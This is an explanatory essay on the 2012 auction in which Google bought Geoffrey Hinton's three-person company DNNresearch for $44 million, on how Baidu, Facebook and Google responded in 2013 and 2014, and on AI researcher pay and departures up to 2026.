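# The DNNresearch auction of 2012 and the competition for deep-learning researchers

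## The sale of DNNresearch, as its participants describe it

DNNresearch was a three-person company: Geoffrey Hinton, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They incorporated it in 2012 and sold it to Google for $44 million in an auction that December. A few weeks before the auction, they had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a kind of program that most artificial intelligence researchers had long ago given up on. The sale was an acquihire, meaning that Google bought the company mainly to employ its staff.

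Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and the London start-up DeepMind bid against Google. Within eighteen months of the auction, Facebook had founded a research lab, Google had bought DeepMind, and Baidu had hired Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning project. How much of this competition the auction caused depends partly on what the companies already wanted in 2012 and partly on what they learned from the bidding.

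Nearly all the detail about the bidding comes from Hinton. The fullest account is his 2026 interview with Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field. Hinton is a good witness to his own reasons and the order of events, but he could not know how much Google or Baidu was prepared to spend. He was also speaking as one of the sellers, some thirteen years later.

### Neural networks before 2012

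A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, and the network learns when a training procedure changes these strengths. Backpropagation, the procedure that Hinton and his colleagues made popular in the mid-1980s, compares the network's answer on an example with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can handle cases that were not in its training data. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Hinton credits several groups with inventing backpropagation. He told Mitchell that his own group's contribution was to show that the method could learn useful internal descriptions of things. The demonstration that persuaded the journal *Nature* used 112 facts about family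 trees, 104 for training and eight for testing.

Most of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the machine reasons from them, but neural networks had some success. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, built a system for reading handwriting that at one point processed more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The approach failed on larger and more complicated images, and it fell out of favour again. Critics also objected on theoretical grounds that a procedure that only ever makes small improvements may get stuck at a mediocre solution, as a walker who only goes uphill ends on the nearest hilltop. Hinton's explanation in hindsight is that the networks needed far more data and far faster computers than anyone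 had.

By the 2000s, the unpopularity of neural networks was affecting careers. In the transcript of StationLM's podcast *The Last Invention*, Hinton recalls that people thought neural-network papers were not even worth submitting to a machine-learning conference. Yoshua Bengio, who kept working on neural networks in Montreal, recalls students who avoided the subject for fear of not getting a job.

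By 2012 there were few deep-learning researchers to hire. Hinton names LeCun, Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber, himself and a handful of others as the believers in neural networks. He says that Stanford had nobody, though in fact Ng was training large networks on graphics chips there by 2009. Hinton thinks the field's few professors got very good students because those students had almost nowhere else to go. Universities were slow to compete for these researchers. In about 2012 (he is unsure of the year), Hinton tried to get his own department to hire his former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov. The department refused because its AI group held that neural networks had already had their quota of posts.

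### AlexNet and the companies' interest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For the 2012 contest, its organisers supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses for each test photograph, and its top-five error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Hinton remembers the best rival methods as stuck at about 25% and AlexNet as reaching 15% or 16%, "depending on how you count it". The contest results are close to his figures: 15.3% for AlexNet, which won, and a little over 26% for the runner-up. His remark about counting may refer to the fact that the winning result averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures.

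Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, using two Nvidia graphics cards that had cost about $500 each when they came out. Training took five to six days.

By Hinton's account, both LeCun and Sutskever realised that a neural network could win the contest. LeCun tried to get students and postdocs in his lab to enter, but they all declined. Sutskever pressed Krizhevsky to enter, whose code for running networks on several cards at once was, Hinton believes, much better than anyone else's. After the result, some of the firmest opponents of neural networks in computer vision conceded the point. One of them, Andrew Zisserman, switched to neural networks, and within about a year his group was making better ones than the Toronto group. If Hinton is right, a buyer in December 2012 was getting a technical lead of perhaps twelve months, and the lasting value of the purchase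 was in the people.

Companies had begun to take an interest in neural networks well before ImageNet, because of speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's group showed that a neural network could identify the speech sounds in a recording, a step called acoustic modelling, slightly better than the best existing technology. A US defence research programme had given speech researchers millions of recorded examples, which vision researchers did not yet have. The big speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google all switched to neural networks, and Hinton told Mitchell that by 2010 it was clear this was the right method. The technique reached the public on Android phones in 2012.

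Hinton offered Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, better speech recognition for free through an intern, but the company declined. This account comes from TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, which summarizes a 2025 talk by Hinton and the Google engineer Jeff Dean and is weaker evidence than a transcript would be.

Google, by contrast, had started a dedicated deep-learning project, Google Brain, in 2011, with Ng among its founders. In 2012 a Google Brain network learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos, and Fortune (2015) dates mainstream interest in deep learning from that result. Hinton says the general public's interest began with AlexNet, though he told Mitchell that the shift towards deep learning had really begun with speech recognition in 2009. By his account, the companies already knew the networks worked for speech, and when they saw them work for vision too,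 they understood that the method was not limited to one kind of data.

Both events came before the auction, so the difference between the two dates matters less than it seems. Google and Microsoft were using neural networks in their own speech research two years before they bid for Hinton's company, so neither company needed persuading about the technology by the time of the auction.

### The auction at Lake Tahoe

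After the vision result came out, large companies began to contact Hinton. Some wanted to hire him, alone or with his two students, and others wanted to fund a company. He concluded that the work was probably valuable, but did not know how much it was worth.

An auction suits a seller in that position. A seller who names a price without knowing what the goods are worth may ask too little, or ask too much and scare buyers off, whereas competing bids show what the goods are worth to the bidders. Hinton credits the suggestion to a colleague who appears in the transcript as "Craig Butler", chair of the computer science department and an expert on auctions. This is almost certainly a mishearing of Craig Boutilier, who also went to Google, in 2015. *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography* lists mechanism design as a research interest, which is the study of how to write rules, including auction rules,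 that produce good results even when all participants act in their own interest. But Boutilier's term as chair ended in 2010, and Sven Dickinson held the post by the time of the sale. Hinton's mistake about the chair is harmless, but it is a reason to treat his other small details as approximate.

Hinton told Mitchell that the three set up the company for the "sole function" of an acquihire. TeamDay, reporting on the talk with Dean, says they did this because of the difference between acquisition money and salary money: "one's 10 times bigger than the other."

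Hinton's ratio is a round number from a talk, but there are plausible reasons for a gap between what companies pay to hire people and what they pay to acquire a team. An employer has to keep a salary in line with those of colleagues, and pays it year by year and can stop. An acquisition is a single decision, in which executives weigh the price against what the team might add to the whole business or what a competitor might do with it. With separate job offers, each bidder could also have picked one of the three or played them off against each other. Buying DNNresearch meant taking all three, along with the source code of AlexNet. By Hinton's ratio, hiring them as ordinary recruits would have cost about $4.4 million in total.

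The auction took place in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe during NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least $1 million. Hinton likes to compare this with the ground floor, where slot machines lit up when a gambler won a thousand dollars or so. DeepMind dropped out fairly early, and the others kept bidding for quite a long time. Hinton does not say when Microsoft left, but he mentions only Google and Baidu when describing the end. When the price reached $44 million, the sellers ended the auction, told Baidu they had received an offer they could not refuse, and went to Google.

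The sale price averages about $14.7 million per person, however the three divided it. Hinton has told the story several times in much the same words. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) also describes the sale as an auction, but it doesn't independently confirm his account, because the source is Hinton telling the story again in a talk moderated by Jordan Jacobs, an investor. These accounts include no statements from the losing bidders.

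### Why the sellers stopped at $44 million

In a June 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said that he has a son with learning difficulties and wanted several million dollars to be sure that his son would never be out on the street. He said he wasn't going to make that much as an academic. He had taught an online course for Coursera in the hope of earning a lot, but there was no money in it, so the only way left, by his account, was to sell himself to a big company.

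Hinton otherwise seems not to have cared much about money. When Carnegie Mellon University hired him in the 1980s, he told the head of his department to choose his salary, and he later discovered that he earned $10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor.

A third of $44 million comfortably covered several million dollars, but a third of the $4.4 million that salaries might have brought would not have. Hinton told Mitchell that at that point the sellers could not imagine what use more money would be, and that they became much more concerned about whom they would work for. Google had an advantage here because Hinton had spent the summer of 2012 there under Dean, as a "64-year-old intern" in Jacobs's phrase, and had got along very well with Dean and liked the group. Baidu had a handicap because Hinton could not fly at the time and so could not have got to China. Since both facts were true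 before the bidding began, Baidu may never have had much chance of winning, and its main effect may have been to raise what Google paid, though Hinton does not describe it that way and Baidu cannot have known.

Because Hinton and his students stopped the auction before Baidu gave up, the price does not show the most Baidu would have paid. In a rising auction that runs to its natural end, the last rival drops out when the next bid would exceed its limit, and the winner pays at most about one raise more than that limit. If Baidu had dropped out at $44 million, its limit would have been clear to within about $1 million. As it is, the price shows only that Google was willing to pay at least $44 million and Baidu at least its own last bid, which Hinton does not give. At least one more raise was probably coming, since the sellers had to break off the bidding. Only the bidders knew how many more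 would have followed, and they may not have decided.

The $44 million price is a low estimate of what three deep-learning researchers could fetch at the end of 2012, because sellers who cared more about money, or less about their future colleagues, would probably have got more from the same bidders.

Outsiders learned very little of this at the time. The University of Toronto's 12 March 2013 announcement, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, confirms the buyer, the three founders and the year of incorporation, and gives the company's "research on deep neural networks" as Google's reason for the purchase. It does not mention a price, an auction or other bidders. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were to move to Google. Hinton would divide his time between the university and the company, working at Google's Toronto office and, for several months a year, at its California headquarters. He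 stayed with Google for about ten years.

The university presented the deal as good news for the department, saying it would support Hinton's graduate students and protect their freedom to choose their research. The announcement also said that Google had just given his group $600,000 for further work on neural networks. This was the only sum it mentioned, and it was less than a seventieth of what Google paid for the company. Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind knew from the bidding how high the price of such a team had gone. Facebook, which Hinton does not name as a bidder, could not have learned the price from the university.

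## How rivals responded in 2013 and 2014

The idea that the auction started the competition comes mainly from the reporter Cade Metz and his book *Genius Makers*. In an excerpt from the book, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, Metz (2021) compares the auction to a starting gun and writes that the losing bidders now had to respond to Google's move. His claim is narrower than the headline, since he writes that the contest at first involved scientists mostly at the four companies that had bid, and that Facebook joined "eventually".

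Baidu set up a new institute in January 2013, and Facebook started a lab that December. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Baidu hired Ng that May.

### Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, January 2013

In late January 2013, about seven weeks after the auction, news came out that Baidu was setting up an Institute of Deep Learning, led by Kai Yu, who ran the company's speech and image recognition team. The institute would have a lab in Beijing and a branch in Cupertino, California, where Baidu had already had an office for about a year. When WIRED visited in April for *'Chinese Google' Opens Artificial-Intelligence Lab in Silicon Valley* (2013), Yu had just hired the branch's first researcher and planned to hire several more by the end of the year. He chose the location for its supply of engineers and scientists, which he said Google was already benefiting from. LeCun, then still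 a full-time professor at New York University (NYU), thought it rather bold to build a whole lab around a technology with so far to go, but said that it might help Baidu attract good people.

Baidu had been working on deep learning for some time before it founded the institute. In *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, Yang and Yu date the company's successful work on it from July 2012, and MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) dates the opening of Yu's Beijing lab to the same month. Yu had an interest in claiming an early date, but Baidu's voice search supports it. The company began using deep learning for that service in November 2012, cutting recognition errors by 25% to 30%, depending on the report. A team that started only after AlexNet's win that autumn could hardly have released a working service by November.

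According to Metz, Yu had also urged Baidu's leaders to recruit Hinton as soon as the AlexNet paper appeared, and a vice president offered Hinton and his students $12 million for a few years' work. Hinton asked whether he could hear other offers first, and Baidu agreed, which led to the auction. Google's $44 million was less than four times what Baidu had offered to hire the same three people, short of the tenfold difference Hinton described between acquisition money and salary money.

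The auction may still have changed how much Baidu's executives cared. Yu, Baidu's chief advocate of the bid, knew that its chances were poor because he had guessed that Hinton's back would keep him from travelling to China and that he would end up at an American company. Yu was content that Baidu had taken part, because he believed that bidding up its American rivals had taught his superiors how important deep learning would become. His account is the most direct evidence for Metz's claim, since he worked for one of the bidders, and an announcement in January fits it well. But the same superiors had been ready to spend $12 million before the first bid. The auction most likely gave a lab already at work a grander name and more money sooner than it would otherwise have had them.

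### Facebook hires LeCun, December 2013

Facebook followed Google and Microsoft into deep learning, according to Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (September 2013). The article describes a group of eight that had only recently begun work on deep learning. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wanted the news feed to choose updates better. Its software already cut the 1,500 updates an average user could see to the 30 to 60 likely to matter most.

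LeCun told Ball, who interviewed him for NYU's Center for Data Science soon after his appointment, that Facebook had first called him and Bengio to ask how to get into deep learning. Schroepfer asked whether LeCun would like to join. LeCun said he was happy at NYU and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then telephoned and got the same answer. LeCun changed his mind after a visit to California, when it was clear that Zuckerberg wanted a very ambitious research lab and would let him stay in New York and keep a part-time post at the university. Facebook's New York office would be up the street from his department.

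More than a decade later LeCun recalled three conditions, which Heikkilä lists in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* as keeping his NYU job, not moving to California and making the new lab's results public. LeCun did not mention publication in the earlier interview, though Ball did not ask about it. Facebook cannot have found that condition hard to accept, because Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager who was helping to assemble the eight-person team, had said in September that its general research would be public.

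Facebook announced the lab, later known as FAIR, on 9 December 2013, with teams planned for New York, London and its headquarters in Menlo Park, as *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reports. LeCun said its purpose was "bringing about major advances in artificial intelligence". Zuckerberg travelled for the occasion to the NeurIPS conference, which was again at Lake Tahoe, a year after the auction. He held a small reception for leading researchers the evening before the announcement and spent the rest of his time there recruiting, according to The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning?*. Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, complained about the uniformed guards who came with Zuckerberg and said that a "boundary between academia and Silicon Valley" had been crossed, as MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*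 (2014) reports.

The Conversation's article calls the lab Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of DNNresearch. Facebook did not say this, but the interpretation is reasonable because the purchase had been public for nine months and Google was already using the technology to search photographs. However, it would be just as reasonable if Google had hired the three researchers without an auction, because it concerns the purchase and not how the purchase was made.

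### Google buys DeepMind, January 2014

DeepMind, the start-up that had bid for Hinton's company with its own shares and soon dropped out, had about 50 employees and no product. It specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward, such as a game score, without anyone telling it which actions were right. In December 2013 its researchers published a paper on software that learned to play seven Atari video games from what appeared on the screen. The software beat an expert human player on three of them. The researchers also gave a demonstration at the NeurIPS workshop that Zuckerberg attended.

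Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, but would not give a price. The news site Re/code put it at $400 million. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes Re/code's sources as saying that the deal was largely a purchase of talent and that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it. Another site, The Information, reported more than $500 million, according to ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. By October, *Google adding to UK DeepMind Acquisition* (Tobe, 2014) was giving the price as $643 million. Some of the difference probably comes from confusion between dollars and pounds, since British newspapers had reported £400 million, which was worth about $643 million that October.

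Even the lowest figure is nine times the price of DNNresearch, but DeepMind was a much bigger company. The reported prices come to between $8 million and $13 million for each of its 50 employees, less than the $14.7 million per person that Google had paid for Hinton's team. But Bengio estimated that DeepMind employed only about a dozen of the world's roughly 50 deep-learning experts, which would put the price at between $33 million and $54 million per expert. Whether the price of a researcher had risen since the auction therefore depends on whom Google thought it was paying for. Bengio believed that the experts were the main reason for the deal. Braun, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in a blog post that week, *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, that the number of people with such skills was in the low hundreds. He thought the price was probably justified if it secured 50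 of them.

The Information reported that Facebook had also been in serious talks to buy DeepMind late in 2013. Braun heard from people at the NeurIPS workshop that both Facebook and Google had shown interest. He guessed that the talks with Facebook had failed because it wanted to hire only a few of the researchers. The two accounts differ on what Facebook wanted, but in both it was competing with Google within weeks of opening its own lab. This competition was a more immediate reason for Google to act in January 2014 than the auction it had won thirteen months earlier.

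The sale solved a money problem for DeepMind's founders. Their investors had put in more than $50 million, and the company had nothing to sell. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led it, has since said that he was spending too much time raising funds and wanted Google's computing power. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, similarly said in December 2013 that Google appealed to academics because of its computing resources and the number of staff it could offer. The founders also asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. They may have learned from losing the auction at Lake Tahoe how little a start-up's shares counted against a large company's cash, but this is a guess.

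### Baidu hires Ng, May 2014

On 16 May 2014, at the opening of a new research centre in Sunnyvale, California, Baidu (2014) announced that it had appointed Ng chief scientist. He was to run three labs: a new one in Sunnyvale, Yu's institute in Beijing (renamed the Beijing Deep Learning Lab), and a second Beijing lab for large-scale data analysis.

Yu had recruited Ng, an old friend who had been dividing his time between AI research and Coursera, the online-course company he had co-founded. In WIRED's *Man Behind the 'Google Brain' Joins Chinese Search Giant Baidu* (2014), Yu recalls urging Ng to concentrate on AI, and Ng says he joined Baidu for the chance to build an international research organisation from scratch.

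Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the Sunnyvale lab and a development office on the same floor. *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) mentions up to 200 employees, and Ng hoped to hire 70 researchers and engineers for the lab by the end of 2015. The planned spending averaged $60 million a year, more than the total price of DNNresearch. With 200 employees, that would be about $300,000 a year per employee, including computers and rent. This is an ordinary budget for an expensive lab and far less than the price per person in the two acquisitions.

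Baidu needed a well-known scientist because its first California lab had hired few people from outside its usual pool of recruits. Yong Liu, a director who left in January 2014, told MIT Technology Review that all of the roughly 30 senior engineers and scientists at that lab were Chinese. Ng brought Adam Coates, a postdoctoral researcher from his Stanford group, and soon hired Bryan Catanzaro, formerly of the chip maker Nvidia. At a party Baidu held for a machine-learning conference in June, some foreign researchers said they had started paying close attention to the company only when Ng joined.

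Deep learning was also making money for Baidu by then. The company used it to choose the advertisements that people were most likely to click on, and in April 2014 its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the technology had helped to raise first-quarter revenue and profit. Baidu therefore had a commercial reason to expand, apart from its earlier bid for Hinton.

### Did the auction start the race?

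*Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google did not disclose the price when it announced the purchase of DNNresearch in March 2013, so the price could influence only the people who knew it. Hinton had signed contracts promising not to reveal the bidders. When asked about them in 2017, he explained that he had signed contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google, but did not mention DeepMind. Metz's account of March 2021 named all four bidders and gave the price as $44 million.

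Hinton hid the bidders' identities from one another. After the conference, Yu happened to fly to Beijing with Li Deng, a Microsoft researcher who had also been involved in the auction, and each spent hours trying to find out what the other knew without revealing anything himself. Microsoft had dropped out for good at about $22 million, half the final price, and may not have learned how high the bidding went.

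Facebook could have heard more about the auction in private. One of the first people it hired for the lab, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, had worked both at Google and in Hinton's group, as *Facebook hires NYU deep learning expert to run its new AI lab* (2013) notes. LeCun had also known Hinton for decades. But nobody involved has said that Facebook knew about the auction, and LeCun's account of his hiring does not mention it.

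| Move | Did the firm know of the auction? | Was the effort already under way? | Would AlexNet alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's institute, January 2013 | Yes, as a bidder | Yes, since July 2012 | Not the lab, which is older than AlexNet; possibly its expansion |
| Facebook's lab, December 2013 | It could have known of the purchase from March; no sign that it knew of the auction | Only since about September 2013 | Yes |
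| Google's purchase of DeepMind, January 2014 | Yes, both buyer and seller | Yes, at both companies | In part; the Atari results and Facebook's interest also mattered |
| Baidu's hiring of Ng, May 2014 | Yes, as a bidder | Yes | In part; Baidu's own results also gave it a reason |

The auction did not start Baidu's Beijing lab, Google Brain or DeepMind, because all three already existed. Everything that happened in 2013 and 2014 came after both the auction and AlexNet's contest win only weeks earlier, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. LeCun thinks that good results were enough to make companies act quickly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls that nearly every mobile speech recogniser was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement, and that image recognition went the same way in 2013, within months.

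A better test is to compare companies that saw the auction with companies that saw only AlexNet. Facebook and Amazon did not bid, yet both built labs. Braun lists Amazon's, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, among the signs of the same rush. Microsoft did bid but made no move in this period as conspicuous as Facebook's, though it already had a strong speech group and kept hiring. If the auction had been the main cause, the bidders would probably have moved and the others lagged. These companies are too few, and differed too much to begin with, to prove anything, but the comparison does not support Metz's headline. Yu's belief that the bidding made Baidu's leaders take deep learning more seriously fits the evidence better, but it concerns only one company.

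The auction could have affected rivals in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. First, the bidders learned what someone else would pay. This could have influenced Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, and it is the only one of the three effects that required an auction.

The sale, which became public in March 2013, also took three leading researchers off the market. Three was a small share of Bengio's 50, but Hinton was one of the three best-known figures in the field, along with LeCun and Bengio, whom Facebook called for advice. Hinton's absence may help explain whom Facebook approached, but it does not explain why the company wanted deep learning. The loss affected Baidu more directly. Yu had tried to recruit Hinton in 2012 and recruited Ng in 2014. If Hinton had accepted the $12 million, Baidu might not have needed a second famous scientist.

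Google, which had bought DNNresearch, was also the only company to buy a whole team in 2013 and 2014, when it acquired DeepMind. Facebook and Baidu built their labs by hiring a leader and letting the leader recruit, although Facebook had apparently considered buying DeepMind. Outsiders probably learned more about what a whole team could fetch from the DeepMind sale than from the DNNresearch sale. Newspapers printed estimates of the DeepMind price within a day or so, and by the time Baidu hired Ng, any company in the industry could know that Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for about 50 people.

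## What pay records show

The DeepMind deal gave the industry a rough price for a whole team of researchers. Individual researchers' pay was harder to find out because companies seldom publish it. The most reliable figures come from the accounts and tax returns that companies must file by law. Employers' remarks are less reliable because employers may have reasons to exaggerate. Press reports of offers are weaker still, since most rely on anonymous sources.

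### Accounts and tax returns

DeepMind stayed a British company after Google bought it, so it had to file accounts every year. In 2016 it spent £104.7 million ($137 million) on "staff costs and other related costs", according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Business Insider, citing a job listing, put the headcount at around 350 that December, which works out to about £299,000 per person. This could overstate pay, because the costs include travel, office equipment and software, or understate it, because the company was growing quickly and probably had fewer than 350 people for most of the year.

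Staff cost per person in 2017 depends heavily on which headcount is used. Staff costs rose to £200 million, Business Insider reported, while the workforce doubled to about 700. That is £286,000 per person using the final headcount, or £381,000 using the average of the starting and final headcounts.

DeepMind's latest accounts, for 2024, do not allow even a rough calculation of the average cost per employee. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, employ the whole workforce. The directors list the group's possible failure to attract and retain talent among the main risks to the business. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the 2024 charge for staff at £1.01 billion, but notes that the accounts from 2019 onwards give no average headcount. For 2019, the Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*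 reports £468 million in staff and related costs and around 1,000 employees, or about £468,000 each.

OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries came to roughly £794,000 per person, and most of the rest was share awards. The average includes some sales and marketing staff, and a few very large awards could raise it considerably.

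| Company and year | Staff costs | Headcount | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2016 | £104.7 million | About 350 in December | About £299,000 |
| DeepMind, 2017 | £200 million | About 700 late in the year | About £286,000 |
| DeepMind, 2019 | £468 million | About 1,000 | About £468,000 |
| DeepMind, 2024 | £1.01 billion | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI's UK subsidiary, 2025 | £258 million | 110 on average | About £2.3 million |

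OpenAI's cost per person in 2025 was nearly eight times DeepMind's in 2016, while British consumer prices rose by a little over a third. The companies employ different mixes of people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The only filed documents that name individual researchers are the yearly tax returns in which American non-profits must list the pay of their best-paid staff. OpenAI, which Sutskever left Google to co-found in 2015, began as a non-profit. Its 2016 return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists Sutskever's total pay as $1,912,282: a salary of $900,000, a bonus of $1 million and $12,282 in benefits. Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, received $819,862, including a $600,000 bonus, and Pieter Abbeel received $429,360. OpenAI also stated in the return that it had no arrangement for paying these people in shares, so the totals do not omit any stock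 awards from OpenAI. When the figures came to light, Metz (2018) described such salaries as one of Silicon Valley's worst-kept secrets in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*.

Sutskever's pay was far above average even at OpenAI. The lab spent $7.06 million on its 52 employees that year, 27% of it on him. The average was about $136,000, though some employees worked for only part of the year.

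By 2023 his pay on the return was only $322,201, Fortune (2024) reported. His market value is very unlikely to have fallen. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm that could promise staff a share of its profits, and such gains need not appear in the non-profit's list of salaries. Later returns are therefore a poor record of what a leading researcher cost.

### What employers have said

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in January 2014 that a world-class deep-learning expert had cost about as much the year before as "a top NFL quarterback prospect", meaning a young player about to enter professional American football (Businessweek, *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines*, 2014).

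Lee did not give a sum, and quarterback prospects' pay varied widely. Andrew Luck, the first pick in the 2012 draft, signed for about $22 million over four years. EJ Manuel, the first quarterback drafted in 2013, signed for about $9 million. On those contracts, Lee's comparison implies about $2 million to $5.5 million a year. Sutskever's $1.9 million in 2016 is just below that range, so Lee may have been exaggerating a little, or thinking of acquisitions as well as salaries. His account of his own staff is more reliable. Microsoft had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years, and he said it would have had more "if the talent was there to be had".

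Eleven years later, in June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta (formerly Facebook) had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said offers that large went to a very small number of senior people and were not simply signing bonuses. Both men had an interest in how the offers were perceived. Altman wanted his staff to look loyal for refusing them, and Bosworth had thousands of existing employees who might ask for the same.

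### Reported deals and offers, 2024 and 2025

The largest sum the press has linked to one researcher comes from Google's August 2024 deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI. Noam Shazeer had helped build an early chatbot at Google but left in 2021, frustrated that the company would not release it, and co-founded Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*).

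Only part of the $2.7 billion went to Shazeer, whose own gain Kahn puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Google also got a team of his researchers and a non-exclusive right to use the start-up's technology, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, and Character.AI's investors had a claim on the money too. The deal was much like the purchase of DNNresearch, except that Character.AI remained a separate company.

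Meta's offers in 2025 were for employment. At the end of July, the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years. After Zuckerberg met with him, Meta raised the offer to about $250 million, with as much as $100 million of it in the first year, and Deitke accepted.

Meta was hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang led it. He had joined when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his data company, Scale AI. FAIR, the lab LeCun had founded in 2013, became part of the group and lost its leading place in Meta's research. In July Meta named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as the group's chief scientist, although LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the group, some of them at FAIR. In November LeCun announced that he would leave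 at the end of the year to start his own company.

### Departures in 2026

In June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). On 19 June John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Reuters, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, which Kahn attributes to the departures.

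Google had tried to prevent such losses by giving some DeepMind researchers special stock awards that vested sooner than usual. Neither man has publicly explained his decision. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so early shareholders stood to gain a great deal. Kahn nevertheless doubts that money was the main reason, because both men were already well paid and Jumper, whom he has interviewed several times, did not strike him as motivated by money. This is only an impression, but it is consistent with Hinton's decision to stop the auction once the price was high enough and choose the employer he preferred.

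In August, Jeff Dean, the engineer Hinton worked under in the summer of 2012, left Google after 27 years to start a company with three colleagues. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives the newest retention figures, from the data company Zeki. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

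These ratios partly measure growth. Suppose two companies each lose a tenth of their staff in a year. One that also grows by 150%, close to Anthropic's annual rate since 2022, hires 16 people for every leaver, while one that grows by 27%, DeepMind's rate, hires fewer than four. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is therefore less impressive than it looks. The fall in DeepMind's own ratio could also reflect slower hiring, but the list of people who have left suggests that departures rose too. Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale.

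### The auction price against a 2025 package

Google paid about $14.7 million per person for DNNresearch in December 2012. American consumer prices rose by about 41% between then and July 2025, making that about $20.6 million in 2025 dollars. Deitke's reported $250 million is twelve times as much.

But Google paid the $44 million for a company and its source code, and still had to pay the three researchers for their work afterwards. Meta's package covers four years of work, an average of $62.5 million a year. Such packages consist largely of shares, which may rise or fall in value before the employee can sell them. Companies usually hand over the shares in stages, called vesting, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. The $250 million figure is what unnamed people say Meta promised, and nobody has published what Deitke has received.

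Baidu's first offer to Hinton is a fairer comparison with Deitke's package, because both were offers of employment. Baidu proposed $12 million for a few years' work by three people, which was $4 million each, or about $5.6 million in 2025 money. Deitke's package is more than forty times that. Greater fame cannot explain the difference, since Hinton was one of the best-known scientists in his field and Deitke was 24.

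### Why pay rose

The usual explanation for high pay is that few people can do the work. This was plainly true in January 2014, when Bengio counted about 50 deep-learning experts in the world. By August 2026 Zeki was tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at just ten companies. Zeki's definition is much broader than Bengio's, but the supply of trained people has clearly grown many times, which on its own should have pushed pay down. The shortage is now of people with experience training and improving frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day, and Nolan notes that this group is fairly small. Most of that experience comes from working at the few companies that build such models, so an employer in a hurry has to hire from its rivals.

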